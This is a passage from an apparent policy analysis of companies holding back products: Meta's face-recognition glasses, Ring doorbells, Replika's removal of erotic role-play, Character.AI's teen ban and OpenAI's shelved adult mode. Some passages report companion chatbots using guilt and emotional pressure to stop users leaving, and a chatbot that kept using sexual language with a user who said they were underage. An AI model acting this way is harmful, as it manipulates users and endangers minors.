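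In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's smart glasses to face search and other public services so that they could learn the names, and sometimes the home addresses, of people they met. They did not release their software, but they published advice on how people could remove themselves from those services. Meta replied that its glasses had no face recognition and that the same method would work with a photograph from any camera. That was true, but people are more likely to notice a stranger pointing a phone at them than one wearing ordinary-looking glasses.

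These substitutes are weaker than what the largest companies could build. PimEyes searches the open web but not the main social networks, and its users often have to work out the name from the pages where a picture appears. Meta already holds names and photographs for billions of people, so it could show a stranger's name immediately, even to someone who had never heard of a face search engine. By contrast, when OpenAI held back voice cloning, ElevenLabs was already selling a very similar product.

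### Doorbells that recognise visitors

Large companies do sell face recognition to the public when it identifies only people the owner has named. In December 2025 Amazon launched Familiar Faces for its Ring doorbells in the United States. An owner can name up to 50 people, such as relatives and neighbours, and then receives alerts with the name of the person at the door instead of general alerts. The feature is off until the owner turns it on. Google has sold a similar feature with its Nest cameras for years.

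Familiar Faces can't tell the owner who a stranger is, but to check for a match it still has to scan the face of everyone who comes to the door, including delivery drivers and children who never agreed to this. Amazon says it deletes unnamed faces after 30 days.

Amazon does not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which all have laws restricting private use of face recognition. Google does not offer its version in Illinois either. These exclusions match the laws so closely that the laws are almost certainly the reason for them, rather than a general worry about harm. Amazon's case also shows that such laws in two states and a city need not keep a product off the rest of the American market.

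### Meta's plan for NameTag

On 13 February 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its smart glasses, possibly that year, under the internal name Name Tag. Engineers had considered two versions, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026). One would recognise only people connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, which is fairly similar to Amazon's doorbell feature. The other could name strangers if they had a public account on a service such as Instagram.

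| Product | Whom it can identify | Available to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| PimEyes | People with pictures on the open web, though often without giving a name | Yes, by subscription |
| Ring Familiar Faces | Up to 50 people the owner has named | Yes, except in Illinois, Texas and Portland |
| NameTag, narrower version | People connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms | No |
| NameTag, wider version | Anyone with a public account | No |

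The most damaging part of the report was an internal memo in which Meta's staff proposed launching during a "dynamic political environment", when they expected the civil society groups most likely to attack the company to have "their resources focused on other concerns". Consumer Federation of America's *Over 60 Civil Society Groups Oppose Meta’s Plan to Integrate Facial Recognition* (2026) quoted the passage on 31 March, when it announced a protest letter from 64 organisations.

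Other critics had responded sooner. On the day of the Times report, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) asked the FTC and state authorities to investigate and to block the feature's release. Three senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in March. In April more than 70 organisations, led by the ACLU and including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), sent a letter telling Meta to "immediately halt and publicly disavow" the plan, according to Biometric Update's *Meta urged to halt facial recognition glasses rollout, disclose law enforcement ties*. The leaked memo had alerted opponents who Meta's staff may have hoped would be too busy to respond.

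Meta did not disavow the plan. In a statement quoted in Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy*, Meta said that competitors offered this type of product and "we do not", and promised "a very thoughtful approach" if it ever released one. It is not clear which competitors Meta meant, since Amazon's doorbells recognise only people the owner has named and PimEyes does not make glasses.

On 4 June WIRED reported that much of the face-recognition software was already in Meta AI, the phone app that owners need for the glasses. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. WIRED found three AI models in it, according to Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026): one to detect faces, another to crop them and a third to turn each face into a faceprint, which the phone could compare with faceprints stored on it. The system would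 alert the wearer to a match. Meta had added core components as early as January. By May it seemed to have renamed the feature "Connections", with text inviting users to "remember the people you met".

The feature was dormant, so customers could not use it. A Meta spokesman, Ryan Daniels, called the findings "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features. Meta also said it was not building a central database of faces. That may be accurate, but WIRED reported that Meta could update the database on each phone, so the company could have supplied faceprints of people the wearer had never met. EFF independently examined the app's code and confirmed the main findings.

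Meta removed the software the next day. WIRED compared the two versions of the app and found no libraries named for face recognition in the one from 5 June (Ars Technica, *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code*, 2026). Meta denied that the timing was related to the article (Constantin, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, 2026). A coincidence is hard to believe after the code had stayed in the app for five months. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said the company had made no final decision "on what to do here, if anything".

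Meta gave up almost nothing by removing the code, because it could restore it in any later update. EFF pointed out that the company would not say whether it planned to bring NameTag back or what it had done with any data from internal tests.

### NameTag since the removal

Within about a month, Meta was defending the idea in public. Bosworth told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that Meta was exploring several uses for face recognition, including one for people with impaired vision (Hutchinson, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, 9 July 2026). He said the system would store encrypted data on the user's own device and recognise people the wearer had already met, according to PCWPlus' *A Meta nagyon szeretne meggyőzni arról, hogy tök oké arcfelismerővel rohangálni*. The system he described is much closer to the narrower version than to a tool for naming strangers.

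Meta kept working on related technology. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a patent document, published in August, for glasses that would recognise the people at a dinner party and edit clips of them into a highlight reel. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the document is weak evidence that Meta will launch such glasses.

In September a parent in Illinois and a parent in California sued Meta, with their children as co-plaintiffs. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reports their allegation that Meta collected children's photographs from Facebook and Instagram for the glasses' face recognition software and to train other AI models. The plaintiffs want the fixed payments that BIPA sets for each violation. Meta says the suit is "without merit". A company can face a biometric lawsuit over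 a feature it never launched, because BIPA covers collecting the data as well as selling a product.

The most recent pressure came from the Senate, where Ron Wyden and Edward Markey accused Meta on 29 October of selling a product "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" (Slashdot, *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*, 2026). Their letter was mostly about the pictures that Meta's glasses already take and the company's use of them to train AI. Meta had until 25 November to answer (Mangalam, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*, 2026). It does not appear to have launched NameTag since then, or ruled it out.

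### The case for naming faces

Blind people have the strongest claim to this feature because they can't tell which friends are in a room until those friends speak. Even the senators who questioned Meta in March accepted that face recognition "may offer real benefits for blind and visually impaired users" (Senator Markey's office, 2026). People with face blindness, who can't reliably recognise even relatives, would benefit too, as might some people with dementia.

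Blind users have already lost features because companies held back. Facebook's automatic photo descriptions named these users' friends until the company shut down face recognition in 2021. Be My Eyes users lost descriptions of faces for a time in 2023. Privacy campaigners seldom consider these losses, although these users had no part in the misuse that the companies feared.

But helping blind people is mostly an argument for recognising acquaintances. Sighted people can't tell a stranger's name by looking, so a blind person doesn't need that ability to be on equal terms. Glasses that recognised only people who had agreed to it would meet most of the need. The New York Times reported that Meta had planned to offer Name Tag first at a conference for blind people and then to the general public. Critics could reasonably suspect that Meta wanted sympathetic first users for a product it meant to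 sell to everyone, though it would still have helped those users.

The wider version has its own benefits. A woman meeting a man from a dating app could check that he was who he said he was, and someone at a conference could avoid the embarrassment of forgetting a name. But the senators warned in their March letter that glasses could link faces to names, workplaces or personal profiles and create "serious risks of stalking, harassment, and targeted intimidation". The wearer gets the benefits, while most of the risk falls on people who never chose to take part, may not know that anyone has identified them, and cannot change their faces as they could a leaked password.

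### Lawsuits, reputation or lack of demand

Lawsuits explain part of the record. Meta ended photo tagging after a $650 million settlement, and EFF argues that it stopped only because of the legal and financial consequences. Amazon doesn't offer face recognition on its doorbells in Illinois or Texas, which also suggests that the law matters. But if the law were the only obstacle, a large company could leave out those two states and sell glasses that name strangers in most of the United States, and none has. Schmidt also announced Google's refusal four years before users sued Facebook over its tags.

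The memo about NameTag is the best evidence that reputation matters. It describes waiting until Meta's critics were busy, which companies rarely put in writing. Meta's staff would have had no reason to wait if they had expected only lawsuits, since a class action can arrive at any time. They thought that D, the expected cost of releasing the feature, had fallen for a while and might rise again. The removal of the code a day after WIRED's article also looks like a response to bad publicity.

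People disagree more about how much money the companies gave up. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told Allyn that their reluctance was telling "when there's so much money to be made on it". Yet the clearest consumer market so far has been for small subscription services, and people will seldom bother to take out a phone and photograph a stranger. Smart glasses remove that effort and give Meta a device to sell, so a popular feature could bring in revenue even if it were free. In the earlier example, a firm with D = 18 holds back the feature when the forgone profit, V, is 10. If the success of smart glasses raises V to 20, the firm releases the feature, even though no rival has released it and the firm's fear of harm has not changed.

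This explanation fits the timing better than a change of conscience does. Bosworth called the feature hugely controversial in 2021, the year Meta's first camera glasses went on sale. Five years later, after millions of people had bought a pair, Meta was preparing the software. The controversy continued, and in July 2026 New York banned smart glasses from all 1,240 of its courts, according to Constantin.

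A rival's launch could also change these companies' decisions. Several observers told Allyn in 2023 that large companies would eventually have to offer face search, just as ChatGPT's launch had led them to release chatbots they had kept in their laboratories. Three years later this has not happened. PimEyes and Clearview AI did not force Google or Meta to follow, perhaps because neither took customers from them. A competing pair of glasses that named strangers might take customers from them.

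### Fifteen years without a launch

Google scores well on the company outcome. It has not released a general tool for naming strangers in the 15 years since Schmidt's announcement, although he set no end condition and never promised the refusal would be permanent. OpenAI has kept its narrower restriction for three years. Meta is harder to score because it carried out the 2021 shutdown and has not sold a product that names strangers, but it put most of the necessary software on customers' phones while telling the public it was still considering the idea. Outside pressure, more than any promise, seems to have kept NameTag off the market in 2026.

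The market outcome is mixed, but better than for voice cloning. Anyone who pays for a subscription can search for a stranger's face, which is enough for a determined stalker. But no large company appears to sell glasses that name strangers as the wearer looks at them, and most people can still expect passers-by not to know who they are. The large companies' restraint has probably helped preserve this anonymity, because no small company has both Meta's collection of named faces and millions of pairs of glasses in use.

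## What happened when companion apps removed romantic chat?

Replika and Character.AI, whose main product is an AI companion, took away conversations that people were already having every day, whereas Google and Meta held back face search before customers had come to depend on it. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 and restored it for earlier customers seven weeks later. Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters in November 2025, after families had sued it over teenagers' deaths, and does not appear to have lifted the ban. Both companies were under legal pressure before they made these changes. Users who lost these chats could find them on smaller apps, often with weaker safeguards.

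### Seven weeks without erotic role-play

The San Francisco start-up Luka launched Replika in 2017 as a chatbot friend. Basic chat was free, but subscribers could make the chatbot their partner or spouse and exchange sexual messages with it. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues give the price as $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, and report that about half of users were in a romantic relationship with their Replika.

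On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. It gave the company 20 days to comply and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Luka tightened Replika's age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide.

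The Italian order covered only people in Italy, and its complaint about sexual content concerned children, so Luka did not have to remove romantic chat for everyone. It could have withdrawn from Italy or kept the feature for adults whose age it had checked. De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to the order, but Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that the two were unrelated and that she wanted to set safety standards. The timing makes it unlikely that they were entirely unrelated, though Luka may already have been planning the change. Outside Italy, the removal counts as restraint because no law clearly required it, although a regulator had just threatened the company.

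Luka did not warn its users, who found out when a chatbot that had previously played along replied "let's change the subject". Many described heartbreak and rejection on Reddit, where moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let users return to the original version, including erotic role-play, but only if they had joined before 1 February.

The regulator pursued its case for two more years and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025) reported that the regulator found Replika had lacked a legal basis for processing users' data and had no age-verification system. Neither finding was about erotic chat between an adult and a chatbot. The regulator's announcement, Garante privacy's *AI*, notes a pending court challenge to the decision and a new inquiry into how Luka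 trained its model.

### Measuring the distress

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Reddit forums with "replika" in their names, written by 3,784 users in January and February 2023. They compared posts from before 3 February with those from that day onwards. They used software to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral, and a word list to find mentions of mental health problems.

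| Measure | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

To rule out a seasonal pattern, the researchers looked at the same weeks of 2022. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023 but fell by 1 point a year earlier. The two averages were 1.84 standard deviations apart (d = 1.84), and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The researchers also made a comparison with an ordinary Replika update in June 2023, after which negative posts became slightly less common, and got almost the same figure, 1.87.

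These effect sizes are calculated from daily averages over hundreds of forum posts. Such averages vary much less than individuals do, so a shift in the forum's mood can produce a very large d even if most users were only mildly upset. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had classified as sad. Sixty-five explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing the Replika.

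Two surveys by the same team help explain the reaction. In the first, 101 users recruited from Replika forums rated themselves as closer to the chatbot than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. In the second, 120 users imagined losing various things for good and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet.

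De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit data cannot establish causation, so they also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. When the imagined update made their companion cold and uninterested, mourning averaged 51 out of 100, compared with 8 when nothing changed. An option to return to the old version lowered the average from 51 to 39. Luka's reversal therefore probably helped, but the experiment suggests it would not have undone all of the harm. However, people do not always predict their own feelings well, and these participants were reacting to a paragraph of text.

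The study is good evidence that suddenly withdrawing a companion's intimate behaviour hurts some of the people attached to it. It cannot show how many, because people who post on a Replika forum are more invested than the average user, and their posts do not include medical diagnoses. It also cannot separate the effect of losing erotic chat from the effect of Luka removing it with no warning and little explanation. The study did not examine whether anyone was better off. Some users had complained before the removal that their Replika made unwanted sexual advances, and users who felt relieved, or who gave up the app and saw more of their friends, had little reason to post about it.

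Later work suggests that how companies handle such changes affects how users react. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) tracked Reddit forums through 19 changes or shutdowns on several companion platforms. According to a summary in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings rose immediately afterwards, and several of these reactions were worse when users had little support through the transition.

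Withdrawing a feature can hurt a company more than never launching it. A company that never launches the feature gives up the profit, V, but no customers ask for refunds or grieve. Luka had sold lifetime subscriptions to people who regarded the chatbot as a spouse, and its most upset customers were also among its most loyal.

### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, lets users create characters and chat with them. *How do teens really use AI companions?*, by Blake, Velloso and Carter, reports that it quickly grew to more than 20 million users and 10 million characters, and that many character creators were young. Unlike Replika, it never sold erotic role-play as a feature, and its rules banned explicit sexual content. But romance was common, and its filters did not always work.

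In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide because of long, intimate conversations with the company's chatbots (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). More families then sued. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling raised D, the expected cost of keeping the product as it was, because a jury might now hear the case.

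Character.AI made several smaller changes before the ban on 25 November 2025. Each came around the time legal action began or later.

| Change | Date | Legal pressure by then |
|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic role-play | February 2023 | Italian order |
| Replika restores it for earlier customers | March 2023 | Italian order still in force, but users were demanding the feature back |
| Character.AI adds pop-ups about suicide prevention | October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit, filed at about the same time |
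| Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers | December 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit and another by families in Texas |
| Character.AI offers parents reports on teenagers' use | March 2025 | The same lawsuits |
| Character.AI bans open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 | Further lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a new California law |

When Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would ban teenagers from chatting with its AI characters, it cited questions from regulators, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025). No law then required companies to impose such a ban.

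In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with the families. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts five cases. The cases ended without a trial, so no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused a death, and other companies still do not know how courts would assign blame.

Character.AI managed its withdrawal more carefully than Luka had. It gave teenagers almost four weeks' notice and limited them to two hours of chat a day in the meantime. It also consulted experts in online safety and gave users lists of mental health resources, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought this was not enough. She said some young users might harm themselves and asked the state to issue a public warning. Teenagers grieved, and Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their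 AI Chatbots* (2025) quotes one who wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days". The company replaced open chat with Stories, in which teenagers choose characters and pick from set options as a plot unfolds.

### Where young users went

A ban on under-18s works only if the company can tell who is under 18. Character.AI uses software to estimate age and can ask for further proof. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of its young users, describes enforcement as weak and says that signing up with a false age was easy, though its evidence that teenagers still get in is anecdotal. In November 2026 state attorneys general claimed that 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts belonged to minors (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). That figure may include abandoned accounts and teenagers who use only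 Stories, so it does not show that the ban failed. If anything, it suggests that the company knows the age of many young users, but it does not measure how many others lied successfully.

Stricter checks drive some users away. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' accounts of overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes one who left a platform rather than let it scan their face, because they feared hackers. Others accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing emotional and creative support too. Another described a chatbot that kept using sexual language after the user said they were underage, which is a reason not to rely on filters alone.

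Smaller companies sought out the teenagers who had lost access. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Reddit threads full of young people asking for alternatives and developers replying with links to their own sites. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, said his core users were "16 to 25, give or take" and that he would be stupid not to profit from people leaving Character.AI. Minh Luong gained his first 10,000 users for OpenCharacter largely by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. His users could use models with the safety training removed, and he said most of the chats he saw were romantic or sexual.

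Some of these sites are worse than the apps the teenagers left. The Bureau found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including a popular one looking for a "perfect suicide partner". On many sites, users only had to tick a box to prove their age. The developer of Seewa AI, which tells users their chats are encrypted, admitted he could read all of them.

The number of teenagers who made this move is unknown. OpenCharacter claimed 100,000 users and Seewa fewer than 400, compared with Character.AI's 20 million. Some teenagers may have moved to general chatbots or lied about their age, and others may have stopped altogether. The Bureau's reporting shows that the ban pushed some young people towards more dangerous products, but the ban would still have reduced harm overall if most of the others stopped.

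### Laws written after the deaths

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and must remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and on disclosing that the companion is an AI. For users the operator knows to be minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break. The operator must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. Mills points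 out that, like BIPA in Illinois, the law lets people sue without waiting for a regulator. But the duties are modest, and neither state bans erotic chat for adults or requires companies to do what Character.AI did for teenagers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry on 11 September 2025, seven weeks before Character.AI announced its ban. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI but not Luka, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Such orders are not accusations, but the FTC can use what it learns in later cases.

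Congress has been slower. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the day before Character.AI's announcement, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify ages. Congress does not appear to have passed it or any other general law on companion chatbots by early December 2026. On 30 November, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) called for replacing voluntary commitments with a legal duty of care, which would require chatbot companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.

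Opponents of a ban think such laws repeat the mistakes of social media regulation. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and argues for parental controls and targeted safeguards rather than age verification and blanket bans. Both approaches have trouble with the small sites that picked up Character.AI's teenagers. A ban that only large companies obey sends children to worse sites, and parental controls don't help on a site the parents have never heard of.

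### Loneliness against dependence

One argument against Luka's removal of romantic chat from Replika is that it punished adults for the company's own failure to keep children out. Adults can legally read erotic novels and watch pornography, and an erotic conversation with a chatbot involves no other person who could be hurt. Many people who want one are lonely, and some have disabilities or losses that make a human partner unlikely. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), though mostly about the dangers, cites an earlier study by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, largely because users felt heard. In other studies, Replika users reported fewer suicidal thoughts.

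Companion app companies earn more when users become more dependent. Julian De Freitas and his colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on the six most-downloaded companion apps and found that 37.4% of the chatbots' replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or hints that the user could not leave. According to the Bureau, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The founder of Seewa AI built a system that emails absent users about their last conversation, with lines such as "I miss you". It is hard to call staying a free choice when the product manipulates users' feelings to keep them from leaving.

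Evidence on dependence is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with AI to lower well-being, because users spent less time with people. The trial is better evidence of cause and effect, but volunteers assigned to a chatbot for three weeks are unlike people who sought one out. Luong said his heaviest users, the top 1%, spent three to four hours a day on OpenCharacter. A small group like this could be seriously harmed even if the average effect is close to zero.

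These studies are about companionship in general, so they can't show whether sexual content makes dependence worse. The case for restricting minors is stronger than for adults, because minors have less experience of relationships and several of those known to have died were teenagers. For adults, the evidence supports rules against manipulative design more strongly than removing erotic chat.

### One promise reversed, one ban kept

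Replika scores badly on the company outcome because Luka, its maker, restored the feature within two months to the customers who had complained most. But Luka would have struggled to keep the feature off, because erotic role-play was one of the main reasons people paid for Replika. V in the earlier example was therefore a large part of Luka's business. Amazon, by contrast, lost almost nothing by refusing police departments.

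Character.AI has done better, although the ban probably cost it less than it seems. Its computing bill was $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never passed $5.3 million a month, according to court documents reported by 404 Media and relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). When each conversation costs more than it earns, losing teenagers who chat for free can save money in the short run. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but its filings also indicated that the business was unsustainable even without the legal problems, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

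A new owner may soon decide whether the ban stays. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and a court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The terms exclude under-18s' accounts and data from the transfer. The buyer has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards, but the product has never made a profit, and admitting teenagers again would be one way to find more customers.

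Neither removal kept romantic chat off the market. Adults who wanted erotic chat could get it from other apps throughout. Janitor AI, which allows explicit role-play, launched in June 2023, three months after Replika's reversal. Larger companies later became interested too, with xAI selling flirtatious companions and OpenAI planning its "adult mode". People in Britain make between 46 and 91 million visits a month to 110 AI companion sites, according to an analysis cited by the Bureau. Teenagers lost easy access to the best-known app, which may have kept out some who were only curious, but anyone willing to tick a box could still find an AI partner elsewhere.

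## Why did OpenAI shelve erotic chat when a rival was selling it?

OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for adults, postponed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026. Its rival xAI had been selling a flirtatious companion since July 2025. Replika's maker depended on romantic chat for much of its income, but hundreds of millions of people already used ChatGPT for other things, so OpenAI stood to gain fairly little from adding erotica. It could also lose a lot, as families were already suing over users' deaths. Around New Year 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced millions of sexualised pictures, some of them of children, which made the idea look worse and reportedly alarmed OpenAI's investors.

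### Five months from announcement to hold

In August 2025 Sam Altman was still citing the lack of sexual chat as a sign of OpenAI's good judgement. A podcast host asked him to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning the AI race. After a five-second pause, he said OpenAI hadn't "put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet", according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*. He agreed that such a feature would get people to spend more time in the app.

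On 14 October, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He explained that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT to protect people with mental health problems, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for everyone else (Ekpotu (2026), in *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*). He wrote that OpenAI could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" and would check ages more thoroughly before the launch. The next day, he answered his critics by comparing the policy to film ratings and saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the ‘moral police of the world’*).

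The announcement seems to have been improvised. It surprised OpenAI's own press team, according to Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025), and came only hours after the company introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on users' wellbeing.

Altman's two positions conflict less than they seem to, because writing an erotic story at an adult's request is different from building a character designed to keep people talking. But money probably played a part too. Altman made the announcement amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT (Axios, *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means*, 2026). An expert on dating chatbots quoted in O'Brien's *Dating chatbot expert* (2025) thought erotic content would bring OpenAI "quick money".

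OpenAI did not release the feature in December as planned. Altman had declared a "code red", ordering staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT more intelligent and more pleasant to use, and Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March OpenAI postponed it again, saying it wanted to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users right now". According to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*, the company still intended to release adult mode but needed more time.

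Less than three weeks later, on 26 March, OpenAI confirmed a Financial Times report that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. OpenAI does not appear to have launched the feature by early December 2026.

### What OpenAI said and what insiders said

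OpenAI gave two reasons for shelving erotic chat, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. It wanted long-term research on how erotic chat and emotional attachment affect people, because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". It also wanted to drop "side quests" and concentrate on products such as coding assistants. The other reasons come from newspaper reports that relied largely on unnamed sources.

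| Reason for holding back | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Too little evidence about the effects on users | OpenAI |
| Other products matter more | OpenAI |
| Users could become dependent, and minors would get past the age checks | OpenAI's advisory council, according to The Wall Street Journal |
| Erotica does not fit the company's mission | Some employees, according to the Financial Times |
| The risk to OpenAI's reputation is too high for the likely profit | Some investors, according to the Financial Times |
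| The models also produced illegal sexual scenarios | People familiar with the work, according to the Financial Times |

The lack of evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the evidence was just as thin in October, when Altman said OpenAI was ready. The advisers' objections don't explain the timing well either. The council unanimously opposed adult mode in January, and one member warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach". But OpenAI had already told the council it would go ahead regardless, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, and it kept to that plan for about two more months.

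A change of business strategy fits the dates better. OpenAI shelved adult mode in the same week that it announced it was closing its Sora video app, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Gus Hurwitz, a technology policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he would see the move first as "simply a pure business decision". Investors reportedly asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggested that this objection may have been decisive.

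A rough calculation shows why the investors might have thought so. ChatGPT had about 50 million paying consumers in March 2026. If adult mode had attracted another million at $20 a month, it would have brought in $240 million a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue had already passed $20 billion in 2025, according to a news story carried by LexisNexis, so the gain would have been about 1%. But OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just told investors that they were among the main risks to its business. If another user had died after months of erotic conversation with ChatGPT, the company could easily have lost more than the feature earned.

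The technical problem makes it harder to call the decision restraint. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers trained them on data that included such content, the models also wrote about bestiality and incest, and the engineers struggled to filter this out. OpenAI's model could write erotica, but the company couldn't reliably limit it to the kind it wanted to sell. The general ban on erotica still counts as restraint, since OpenAI could lift it tomorrow and accept the results, but the hold on adult mode was partly a delay to improve quality.

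OpenAI also did not say which research findings would end the hold or who would judge them, so it could cite almost any study as a reason to launch, or wait indefinitely for a better one.

### Telling adults from teenagers

Adult mode depended on keeping children out, and OpenAI does not know how old most of its users are. It estimates whether someone is under 18 from how they use ChatGPT. When OpenAI is unsure, it gives the user the restricted version. Adults restricted by mistake can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

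The Wall Street Journal reported that the system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million children. Fewer would have reached the erotica, because users would have had to switch adult mode on and most children would never have looked for it. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof (Engadget, *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*).

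OpenAI could have made the system stricter, but it would then have mistaken more adults for teenagers. Police make the same kind of trade-off when they set the threshold for a face match. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in March 2026, of whom perhaps 800 million were adults. If a stricter setting wrongly treated 5% of those adults as teenagers, 40 million people would have to send in a selfie or use a chatbot meant for teenagers.

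OpenAI could have asked for proof of age only from users who wanted erotica. Altman's phrase "verified adults" seemed to promise this, and Ekpotu describes a setting that users could turn on only after verifying their age. The Next Web, however, reports that OpenAI planned to rely on its age predictions instead of hard identity checks. Many adults would dislike giving identification to a company that also stores their sexual conversations, and some teenagers would use a parent's ID. Still, a stricter check would have dealt with much of the problem. OpenAI shelved the feature rather than changing the check, which suggests that errors in age prediction were not its only worry.

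### Ani and "spicy" mode

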